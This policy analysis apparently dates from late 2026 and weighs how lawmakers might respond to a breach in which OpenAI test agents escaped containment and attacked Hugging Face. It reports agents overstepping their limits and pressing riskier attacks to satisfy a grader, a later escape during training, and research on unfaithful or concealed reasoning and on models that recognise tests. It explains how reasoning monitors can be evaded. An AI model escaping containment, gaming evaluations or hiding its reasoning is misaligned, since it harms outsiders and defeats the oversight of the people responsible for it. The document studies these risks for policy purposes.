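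Auditors also depend on the companies that hire them, as Bio-Test depended on its clients. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's experts suggested that the state could assign auditors to companies. Campaigners proposed much the same for toxicology laboratories in 2020, so legislators could avoid repeating this weakness in AI law.

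**Incident reporting** had advanced furthest in law, though each state set its own thresholds and deadlines. Illinois will require a report within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, published in 2025, sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

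Reporting is unreliable when companies can decide which incidents count. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of agents, but told state investigators about more than 80. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks. If the numbers are right, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed about a third of the cases it reported to investigators.

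**Safety cases** became mandatory for Britain's offshore installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to submit a structured argument, backed by evidence, that each installation was safe enough. AI researchers have adapted the idea. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that one of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, and METR reviewed it. Under the EU's code, developers must similarly justify their judgment that a model's risks are acceptable. No standard yet specifies how strong the evidence has to be.

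A safety case can fail if one of its assumptions is false. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that its test environment was isolated. A good safety case for the July test would have named that assumption and explained what would happen if it didn't hold. But most AI safety cases so far have concerned a model's release, which is too late to prevent an accident during development.

**Monitoring of written reasoning** was the method best suited to the breach. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second AI system can read it and alert staff to signs of misconduct. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but it had not turned the monitors on for the tests that led to the breach. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved that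 system after the breach, knowing what had happened, so the version it had in July might have done less well.

The company now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use software tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On September 20 another agent escaped during a training run. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours.

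The notes can also mislead. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only about 25% of the time. In the same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that punishing a model for writing down its plans to cheat could teach it to cheat without writing them down. A law that rewarded companies for clean-looking notes might therefore make the notes useless for detecting misbehavior.

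Incident reporting had advanced furthest in law, but SB 53 did not cover the breach. Monitoring could probably have stopped the breach, but no organization had written a standard for it and no American law required it. The earlier cases suggest that legislators in a hurry would be more likely to extend existing reporting laws than to require monitoring. More reporting would give legislators more information about future incidents, but it would do less than monitoring to prevent them.

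### Tests that models outgrow

A dangerous-capability test is most reassuring when the model fails it. Once a model completes nearly every task, the test cannot show how much more the model can do. METR, for example, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to complete them, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That estimate depends on having enough tasks that the model usually fails.

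A small test can reassure people too much, even when the model fails every task. A model that succeeds at 14% of hacking tasks would still fail all 20 tasks in a test about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A 14% success rate would be very useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

The July breach revealed a danger in writing harder test tasks. OpenAI's hacking test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. Before the breach, no OpenAI model had correctly solved 198 of them, and some of those may have had no solution. The 198 tasks made up about 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some agents tried increasingly risky ways to get an answer instead of giving up.

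Unlike a car crash test, a hard enough test of an AI model's hacking ability can harm outsiders if the containment fails. Any law that requires such tests would also need to set rules for running them safely, which most of the proposals from 2026 do not emphasize. OpenAI is now training its models to recognize impossible tasks and stop.

### Models that recognize tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but a language model may learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, because test questions often look artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. They scored how well each model told the two apart, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect result. The best model, Gemini 2.5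 Pro, scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

This does not show that the models behaved differently once they recognized a test. But Anthropic, and OpenAI with the testing group Apollo Research, found in tests later that year that models sometimes do, and that they can misbehave more when less aware of being tested. Regulators may then learn little from a good score about how a model will act in ordinary use.

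Unlike the diesel cars, the agents in the July breach behaved worse because they were trying to pass a test. They had found published information about the hacking test and reasoned at length about how OpenAI would grade their answers. Many already had the correct answer but inferred that it would not be enough, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grading did not work that way.

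The remedy for the diesel cars was to measure their emissions on ordinary roads. The closest equivalent for AI is to monitor models during real work, which is one reason to value reasoning monitors and incident reports alongside formal tests. This raises privacy problems that a tailpipe sensor does not, and it cannot replace testing before a dangerous model is put to use.

### A policy window or only attention

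There is a fair amount of evidence that the incidents opened a policy window. Lieu and Moran's bill had bipartisan support from the start. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety. OpenAI is now asking for a stricter version of a state law. In California, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). He can start from the detailed proposals in the experts' recommendations.

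The doubters can point out that attention has been much easier to get than votes. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Trump's administration prefers voluntary measures, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so any federal law will need the agreement of both parties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects some openings for legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain.

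The breach was only one reason for the attention. More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice, and many people dislike data centers because of their use of power and water. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites people familiar with Senate talks who said that one bipartisan bill under discussion owed more to the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher than to any hack. If Congress passes a law in 2027, it will be hard to say how much the Hugging Face breach contributed.

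A federal law passed in response to the incidents could even weaken the rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill to oversee advanced AI, would in its original form have barred states from adding their own substantive duties on audits and incident reporting. That could have blocked many of the measures California is now considering. The bill grew out of a draft from June, before the breach. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has since proposed that federal law should override only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to this by December 1.

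By December 1, only 133 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. Congress took 11 months to respond to thalidomide and 16 months to respond to Cerritos, so the lack of a binding law is weak evidence that the breach will not lead to one. Sixteen months from the disclosure would be November 2027. California may act sooner, because its legislators could introduce new bills from December 7.
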